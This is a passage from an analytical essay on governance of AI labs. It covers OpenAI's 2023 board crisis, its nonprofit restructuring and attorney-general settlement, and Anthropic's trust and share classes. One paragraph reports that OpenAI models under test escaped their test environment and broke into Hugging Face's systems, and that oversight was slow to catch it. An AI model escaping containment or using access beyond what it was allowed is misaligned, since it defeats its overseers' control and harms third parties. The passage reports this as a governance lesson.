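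The directors had no reliable successor either. They named Murati interim chief executive on Friday, calling her "exceptionally qualified", and replaced her by Sunday. Toner said Murati wanted the board to make the dismissal legitimate and did not see that its legitimacy depended partly on her. Murati said the board had not followed a trustworthy process and that she had pressed it for a fuller justification. Both accounts may be true, but in either case the directors appointed her without making sure that she would defend the dismissal.

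Secrecy was the board's most excusable mistake. The directors had reason to think that Altman would fight back if he knew. Toner testified that Altman had tried in April 2023 to get D'Angelo to leave the board, citing a conflict of interest that did not meet the board's own criteria, and she suspected the real reason was D'Angelo's more active oversight. But secrecy was no longer needed once the four directors had signed. After that, silence mostly helped Altman, who could talk to employees while the board offered them one vague sentence. The directors may have been worried about lawsuits or about exposing Murati as a source. Still, disclosing the incidents that McCauley later confirmed would at least have given doubtful employees something to consider.

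In *We need to democratize AI* (IAI News), Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas point to an earlier flaw, a structure that made four people accountable to nobody. A board that doesn't have to explain itself can resist investors, but it also has no supporters who understand its reasons. In the game, that means a very low *k*. If Murati and Sutskever had told their colleagues on Friday what they had told the directors, a third of the staff might conceivably have stayed. The share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have encouraged them to side against the board. Bad execution probably explains why the board lost so completely and so fast, but a well-run dismissal might have failed too.

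The legal power to dismiss Altman survived the crisis but passed to a board with new members, and the nonprofit kept control when OpenAI restructured in 2025. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because he had known Altman for a long time and Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on the risks of AGI, testified that the new members lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In March 2024 the board added three directors with backgrounds in philanthropy, law and business, returned Altman to his seat, and set up a whistleblower hotline and a committee on the mission. OpenAI's commitment to control by a nonprofit board persisted in form, but any future board would know that directors had been replaced after the last attempt to dismiss the chief executive.

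Toner and McCauley came to think that better directors would not be enough. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024), they recall joining the board "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's approach. They now believe that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they call for regulation. Taylor and Summers publicly rejected their account of events. One failure by an inexperienced board is weak evidence for so general a claim, and its former members have an obvious reason to blame incentives rather than their own mistakes. Their case is stronger on the narrower point that no regulator had a rule to enforce on the directors' side when staff, investors and Microsoft all opposed them. The board's authority depended on three people being willing to let the company's staff leave.

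## Duties that outsiders can enforce: nonprofit law and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 because the directors would have had little to govern without them. Staff had no such leverage over the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered. When management moved to end the nonprofit's control of the business in 2024, those two officials could take OpenAI to court. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan and spent months negotiating the rest.

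### What a charity may do with its assets

A charity's founders write a purpose into its certificate of incorporation, and everything the charity later acquires has to serve that purpose. Directors can sell a building or license a patent, but they must get fair value, spend the proceeds on the purpose and keep the money away from insiders.

OpenAI's founders accepted these limits in 2015, when they agreed that the nonprofit would not be "organized for the private gain of any person". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quotes those words in a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). In 2019, the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new for-profit business. It kept mainly control of that business and a claim on any profits above the investors' caps, so giving up control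 meant giving up one of its main assets. It was hard to say what price would be fair for control of a company that might build AGI, or whether a charity with OpenAI's purpose could properly sell that control at all.

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to hold its directors to these rules, so someone has to do it for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as their representative. California gives its attorney general, Rob Bonta, primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets, including those that out-of-state nonprofits hold there.

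Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt*, the state's supreme court allowed trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" to sue as well, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one office. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. Later decisions allowed some donors to sue. In one case, the court allowed a suit by a foundation that had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if the university broke the terms. Delaware does not allow donors to bring such suits.

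Even in California, a donor must show that the gift created a trust, which requires intent to create one, property and a charitable purpose. Most gifts come without conditions. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert.

### From the plan of 2024 to the settlement of 2025

Altman had wanted to change the structure well before the board dismissed him in November 2023, though that crisis may have made the change more urgent. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, he shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. According to FindLaw's text of the ruling, one objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control" to reduce "private benefit risk", the legal risk that a charity's resources end up enriching private people.

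In late 2024, OpenAI made public its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The company wrote in an open letter that building AGI would "require far more resources than we'd initially imagined" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Jennings had already opened a review on 9 October 2024, in response to news of the plan. Her office worked with Bonta's and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis.

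In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but it still defended its legal position. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta on 15 May, replying to a petition that urged him to act, and said many of its legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

The Delaware announcement attributes the retreat to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, who have an obvious interest in saying so. OpenAI also faced a threat from Musk's lawsuit. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers had refused to block the conversion for Musk because whether his gifts had created a trust was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she strongly indicated that she would be inclined to block it if they had. It is unclear which threat worried OpenAI more. Both depended on charity law, so an ordinary company would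 have faced neither.

The two states settled with OpenAI in late October 2025. They agreed not to object to the restructuring, rather than approving it outright, on the condition that OpenAI keep a list of promises. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone.

The attorneys general were also bargaining with a large employer. According to the memorandum, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs in California and adds more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. The company's first numbered promise is to keep its headquarters there. A company that can move away has some leverage over a state, as staff who can leave have some over a board. The agreement does not show how much that leverage affected the terms.

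### What the settlement requires

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of stock, Class N. The table lists the terms that matter most for OpenAI's safety commitments.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Where the term runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation's board may choose to give up the Class N stock |
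| Mission | The company has the same mission as the Foundation | The Foundation can consent to a change after giving California 21 days' notice |
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests | The public documents don't define "safety and security" |
| Releasing models | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it | The committee consists of part-time directors |
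| Separate boards | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more director serve only on the Foundation's board | Everyone else may serve on both boards |

The third row is an exception to the usual balancing rule for a PBC. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' returns on safety and security issues, so a stockholder who sued them over the cost of a safety delay would have a very weak case.

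Whoever decides what counts as a safety decision also settles which duty applies. Whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon is plainly a safety decision. A military contract or a feature that lonely teenagers might grow attached to could be described as safety, business or both. This is the kind of gap Hart wrote about. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right. Publishing it would help clarify which decisions count.

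The agreement also gave some legal weight to OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which had named nobody who could enforce it. The company must now publish the Charter and, according to the Delaware announcement, will use its principles to carry out the company's mission. That may be why the promise to stop and assist a rival was still on OpenAI's website in 2026, so its presence there is poor evidence that OpenAI's leaders still believe in it. An attorney general could at least argue that OpenAI is still bound by the promise.

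The Foundation also received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion in October 2025, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The California memorandum gives no figure and requires only that the deal be financially fair to the nonprofit. The Foundation's power over directors comes from its Class N stock, so it would keep that power if new investors diluted its 26%. But the stake gives the Foundation a reason to want the company to be worth as much as possible.

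### The committee's record so far

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He can attend every meeting of the company's board as an observer and receives whatever its directors regularly receive. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily makes the final decision to release a model. The committee can overrule that decision.

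Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more data had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee has power in practice, though OpenAI hasn't said which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. A company can easily accept a week's delay, so holding back a flagship model for six months while a rival released its own would be much stronger evidence.

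The committee's role in a more serious episode is unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", and that the company took a week to realise its models were behind the break-in. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but not whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

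Halting a release would not have helped, because the models were still in testing. The committee also has authority to review how OpenAI develops models, which presumably covers such tests, but it can't intervene in something it hasn't heard about. Aghion and Tirole's point about uninformed principals applies almost exactly. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation can partly remedy this itself, because the memorandum obliges the company to supply the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides.

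### What the nonprofit gave up

The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. For Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, that cap had been tighter than the public description of "up to 100 times" suggested. According to the January 2026 ruling, Microsoft could take up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, $12 billion on $2 billion in 2021, and $60 billion on $10 billion in 2023. The total, $92 billion, was far below the $1.3 trillion that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* had calculated from the multiple of 100. However, the $60 billion limit was due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. If the increases compounded, the limit would have passed $370 billion after ten increases.

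A simplified calculation shows what the nonprofit exchanged. An OpenAI representative testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion", so suppose that investors took the first $250 billion and the nonprofit everything after that. If OpenAI eventually pays out *V* billion dollars, the nonprofit gets *V* − 250 under the old terms and 0.26 × *V* under the new ones. The two are equal when

*V* = 250 / 0.74 ≈ 338.

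If OpenAI pays out $300 billion in total, the nonprofit gets $78 billion under the new terms, compared with $50 billion under the old ones. The old terms are better for it if the total is $1 trillion, when it would have received $750 billion instead of $260 billion. The real break-even point was probably higher, since Microsoft's limit was rising and later investors would also have had claims. Still, the nonprofit gave up the most in the case the cap was designed for, in which AGI makes OpenAI extraordinarily rich. In return, it got a stake it can start spending from now. Not For Private Gain regrets the loss of the cap but counts this as a benefit, and valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

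The restructuring also narrowed the reach of the nonprofit's mission, because the strict duty to ignore profit now covers only safety and security. The company's directors may give some weight to stockholders' returns when they decide on pricing, products, lobbying or how widely to share the technology.

The word "safely" was also removed from the mission, as noted earlier, and the settlement fixed the mission as it then stood in the certificate of incorporation. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, quotes Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor and Reiter's co-author, who considers the deletion "not that consequential" because the Foundation must still attend to safety and has a veto over it. He is probably right about the legal effect, since an explicit duty is easier to enforce than an adverb. But "safely" applied to everything the nonprofit did, without anyone first having to classify a decision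 as a safety matter.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) identifies 20 concessions and describes the outcome as "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but still contrary to the charity's mission.

### A donor who sued too late

Musk's lawsuit tested whether anyone besides a public official could enforce OpenAI's purpose. He had given about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, much of it through intermediaries. He claimed he gave it on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that the money came without conditions, and that giving through intermediaries had ended any right he had to sue. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument about intermediaries in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. She left the question of whether a trust existed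 for the trial.

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. They therefore did not rule on the merits of his claims. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case. Claims for breach of a charitable trust had a three-year limit, and the jury found that Musk had known of OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021 (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*), three years before he sued. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit arm in 2019, as the Daily Journal explained.

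The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had breached a trust, and the two attorneys general were not parties to the case.

A three-year limit on bringing suit works reasonably well when a charity does one obvious thing, such as selling its only hospital. OpenAI changed in stages, with a for-profit arm in 2019, larger deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, and a new structure in 2025. A donor who sues at the first stage has little harm to show, but by the time the harm is plain, the deadline may have passed years ago. Few donors could have paid for such a case. Elon Musk, who did, had founded a competing AI company, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyer called the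 suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk's motives don't make his claim wrong, but they show why donors are a poor substitute for a public enforcer.

xAI's own history shows what happens to a public purpose that has no charity behind it. Musk incorporated the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up the status by May 2024, the same year in which Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. A company can do this with a vote of its own stockholders. xAI held no charitable assets, so no attorney general had a reason to review the change, and the public learned of it more than a year later. Musk controlled xAI and presumably wanted the change, but OpenAI's management wanted its change too, and had to negotiate with two states for a year before it got part of what it had asked for.

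### Nearly the same people on both boards

Charity law best explains why a nonprofit still controls OpenAI. Management had planned since at least 2022 to end that control, and the need for capital gave it another reason to do so. If leaders' beliefs or commercial pressure had decided the outcome, the nonprofit would probably have lost control.

It is much less certain that the Foundation will ever use that control against the company. As Fried and Reiter point out, the Foundation has appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, serve on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court in Musk's case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The settlement gives the nonprofit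 a larger role than that, and it is not encouraging that its chair left this out.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that because so many directors sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

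Fried, by contrast, argues that the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than the board was in 2023, and that a future group could again harm both the investors and the mission. He concedes that the current directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy", but says a structure has to work for decades and for "successors who are not as congenial". Gioino adds that Altman selected the current board himself. That claim goes further than the trial evidence, in which the outgoing directors made the appointments.

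The overlap between the boards makes Aprill's problem worse and, for now, Fried's less likely. Directors who also run the business will rarely risk destroying it, and for the same reason they may be slow to restrain it. Adding independent directors eases Aprill's problem but makes Fried's more likely, so OpenAI could probably not satisfy both critics with any choice of board.

A few directors who serve only on the Foundation's board are meant to address Aprill's concern. Delaware's terms call for two. Kolter was the first, and in September 2026, about a month before the settlement's deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed the second, Paul Christiano. He led research at OpenAI until 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined the safety committee and can observe the company's board without voting. He also advises the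 US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI. California's terms call for "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair, which might in theory mean someone who was already on the board in 2025.

Christiano takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously and knows the technical work well, so he should be harder to mislead about a model than most part-time directors. But two people can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board, and a divided board could still replace them. They will probably have the most influence inside the committee, when it considers whether to delay a particular model.

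The settlement would have given only limited help to the directors of 2023, who gave way in five days. California now gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in who controls the company, in its mission or in the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which is enough time to go to court. But this requirement doesn't cover replacing the Foundation's own directors, which is how the 2023 crisis ended. Delaware's broader right to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" might cover it, but neither state can make researchers stay at a company whose board they have turned against.

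### A stock market listing

OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for an IPO. It had not decided when to list, because some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In November, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December it was aiming for the first half of 2027 and, in the meantime, trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

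Selling ordinary shares to the public would not by itself weaken the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it creates most kinds of new stock with a vote on directors, or changes its certificate of incorporation in ways that would particularly harm the Class N stock. Investors may pay less for the shares because they cannot choose the directors, who must ignore investors' returns when making safety decisions.

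Fried told Gioino that "it wouldn't surprise me" if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement should the structure make it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. A weak fundraising round makes such a request somewhat more plausible, though nothing public suggests that governance put investors off. OpenAI would need the consent of California's attorney general. That office is elected, and Bonta's successors may care less about the agreement than he does.

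## Trustees who elect the board: Anthropic's trust and the power to override it

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect most of its directors. It has no charity above it and no agreement with an attorney general. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI's did. The trust kept its right to a board majority, but the listing gave seven co-founders a majority of ordinary stockholder votes and probably changed who can overrule the trustees.

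### From trustee to director to decision

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and issued it a class of stock, Class T. The stock carries the right to elect and remove a set number of directors, but no right to profits and no vote on ordinary stockholder business. The corporate charter gives the stock this power over directors, so the board cannot withdraw it by passing a resolution.

The number of board seats the trust could fill rose in steps that depended on time and on how much money the company had raised. Anthropic said the trust would elect a majority within four years. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who advised on the design described it as "a kind of modest experiment". *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to elect four of seven directors to February 2026.

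Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that the trust has five positions, that existing trustees fill them by majority vote, and that terms last one year and can be renewed without limit. The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing a trustee. That committee would normally consist of independent directors, but Nasdaq exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The advance notice gives management time to object to an appointment but no power to veto it.

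The founders also helped pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and under the charter in force before the listing, the company had to notify them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If they objected, they had to work through the directors they had elected.

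If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade or replace their directors, who would then have to win a board vote and order management to stop the release. Frazier had not seen any explicit requirement that such a decision go to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself. Anthropic's trustees have a larger but slower power, to change who is in charge, and they would need to use it before the dangerous decision came up.

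### Empty seats

The trust was slow to use even this power. Two of the five original trustees soon left. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023, followed in April 2024 by Paul Christiano, the researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. The trust then had only three members for more than a year, until Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in June 2025.

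The trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. It added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, followed in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, in April. Narasimhan was the fourth director the trust elected, which gave its appointees a majority of the board within the four years Anthropic had promised.

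The trust's majority on the board lasted about a month. Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. For more than four months, therefore, the trust had a legal right to control the board but did not control it, because the trustees had not filled the seat.

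The trustees themselves have also changed often. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining and that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, were leaving. By late October Cuéllar was no longer among the trustees either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
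- Fontaine
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October

The fifth seat was empty. At least nine people have been trustees in about three years, and only Shah has served throughout. Half of the trustees in office at the listing had served for less than six months.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the listing, describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Of these, they have been weakest in AI safety since Christiano left. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), which seems fair. The lack of safety expertise matters less than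 it would on OpenAI's safety committee, because choosing directors mostly requires judgement about people. But if directors and management disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe, and many of the people best able to advise them work for Anthropic.

### Five kinds of stock

The listing created a structure in which most of the people who own Anthropic have little or no say in running it.

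| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
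| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |

The Class F share was new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported beforehand that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the share was meant to insulate them from outside stockholders. Issuing more stock does not dilute the 50.1%. Anthropic warned Class A buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders.

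In the general vote, shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and outside investors with preferred stock elected the third, Yasmin Razavi. The founders now have enough votes to decide all three elections, so the investors have lost control of the one seat they used to fill.

The trust elects four of the seven directors, a majority of one. If the three directors elected by the general vote agree, they need to persuade only one of the trust's four to win a vote. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's seats requires additional approval. Whoever can withhold that approval could stop the trust from choosing a majority on its own. Directors don't have to vote as the people who elected them would like, though, and on most questions they probably won't divide this way.

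Seven co-founders belong to the company that holds the Class F share. An eighth, Ben Mann, does not (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). If a majority of the company's members agree, they control 50.1% of the general vote, so four people can currently decide it. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other stockholders.

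Control of the Class F share does not depend on wealth. Each co-founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. A founder who did so would still have a full say over the Class F share. This makes it easier for the founders to put the mission ahead of the share price, if they want to.

The Class N stock addresses part of the problem of suppliers that also have a large share in a lab's profits. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, and neither has a general vote. But Anthropic's suppliers also have contracts with it, and Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its roughly $900 billion in commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale. Trustees can replace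 directors, but the new directors would have to meet the same commitments. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence that a supplier has used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic.

### After the founders

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. If three remained, two of them could still direct the whole 50.1%.

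After that, ordinary Class A stockholders would decide the general vote, but the trust would still elect the majority of the board because Class T has no expiry date. KSL reports that the board would also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, an arrangement companies once commonly used to slow hostile takeovers. A buyer of most of the Class A stock would have to wait for successive elections to replace the directors it was entitled to choose.

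Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. That is right on paper, at least for electing the board. The founders' departure would also be the best test of whether the trust matters, because while the founders and the trustees want the same things, outsiders cannot tell which of them is keeping the company to its commitments. But trustees who have always worked alongside strong founders would have to take charge with little practice at disagreeing with anyone.

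### Who can overrule the trustees

The stockholder override has existed since the trust was created and does not require the trustees' consent. The lawyers who wrote about the design in 2023 called it "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" and said the required majority would grow as the company gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter described a stockholder override of this kind in May 2026.

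The LessWrong writer loops searched the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 for a power to override the trust and did not find one. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. Loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. This is consistent with the earlier accounts, but it means that outsiders could not check how large a majority was required or which stockholders counted towards it.

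Mowshowitz read the preliminary prospectus in late October and gave a different answer, that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. He does not specify the vote required. His answer is consistent with the new Class E stock, which gives employees no money but, according to Popular AI, does give them a vote on "specified protections".

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the rule changed. Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could override the trust, under terms that Anthropic kept private. Since the listing, founders and employees together can probably override it. It is less certain whether public stockholders also have a role, and a preliminary prospectus can differ from the final one. Stokel-Walker says that the structure is very hard to change and that several parties would have to agree.

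Even if the old rule survived in some form, outside investors could probably no longer use it by themselves. Suppose an override required a fixed share of the general vote. All the Class A stock together has 49.9%, so no supermajority is possible without the founders' share, unless the founders are split. The founders, starting from 50.1%, would need the following support from Class A:

| Majority required | Share of Class A votes the founders would need |
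|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

The seven founders would already have some of it. If 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, as Lichtenberg reports, there are about 17 billion shares in all. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund hold about a third of the company in Class N, so the founders' 1.7 billion shares would be at least 15% of the Class A stock.

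Under either rule, the founders can protect the trust from investors. If Mowshowitz is right, they can also overrule it with only their own employees' support. They may then be able to override the trust by a vote, while OpenAI's staff pressed their board to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave.

If the trust lost its power, Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation. The company told investors that it had planned for the end of Class T to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and that directors would remain bound by its public benefit purpose. Anthropic created the trust because it considered that duty too weak on its own.

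### When guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter worry that mission guardians may do too much because so little holds them back. Guardians whom investors can't remove, and who lose nothing when the company loses money, may pursue their idea of the mission until they do more damage than the investors or the mission can withstand. This could happen even if the guardians aren't fanatics, because a phrase like "the long-term benefit of humanity" leaves sincere people a lot of room to disagree, and nobody is in a position to correct the guardians if they misjudge.

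Their example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that the consumer goods group Unilever bought in 2000 for $326 million. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, were known for their political campaigning, and the merger agreement set up an independent board to look after the brand's social mission. The board's independent members chose their own successors, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about 20 years the two sides mostly avoided open conflict.

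In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel, which in practice meant the Israeli settlements there. Its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, refused to stop, so the company said it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Unilever added that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, said the board had not agreed to that.

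Many American states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel. Arizona, New Jersey and New York together moved to sell about $440 million of Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by selling him the Israeli business outright. He went on selling the ice cream in the settlements under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's sued its parent company to block the sale, failed to get an injunction, and settled that December.

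The dispute resumed in November 2024, when Ben & Jerry's sued again and accused Unilever of stopping it from speaking out about Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting the social mission. Unilever denied wrongdoing. Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying that the independence the founders had negotiated was gone. Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which introduced term limits that forced Mittal off Ben & Jerry's board.

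Both sides ended up worse off. Unilever, whose investors had bought into a much broader business, spent years in disputes over one brand's position on foreign policy. The share sales were tiny relative to the company's value of more than $100 billion, so the direct financial loss was probably small, but the legal and political trouble was considerable. The guardians did not stop the sales they objected to and were left with less say over the brand than before.

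The case is good evidence that a self-selecting board can start a fight that damages everyone. It is weaker evidence that such boards have too much power, because this one lost when Unilever, which controlled the business, got around it by selling part of the business. Whether the withdrawal was a mistake also depends on one's view of the settlements. Someone who thought the board was right could conclude instead that it needed more authority to carry out its decision.

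Anthropic's trustees have more power than the Ben & Jerry's board had, because the directors they elect oversee the whole company. A misjudgement could also do much more harm. If a board shut down a leading lab over a danger that turned out not to exist, it might destroy hundreds of billions of dollars and leave AI development to less careful rivals.

Fried and Reiter therefore prefer Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reports that the deciding difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's control, whereas OpenAI's investors have no such power over the Foundation. A high threshold should keep investors from stepping in over every unprofitable decision but still let them act in a disaster. If the power has now passed to founders and employees, this argument applies only in part. Founders and employees own a lot of Anthropic stock, so they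 also have a reason to stop trustees from wrecking the company. But outside investors would no longer have the protection that made Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic.

### Powerless when it matters

Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, thought the override was the trust's main defect. In *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published in May 2024, he pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The company had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

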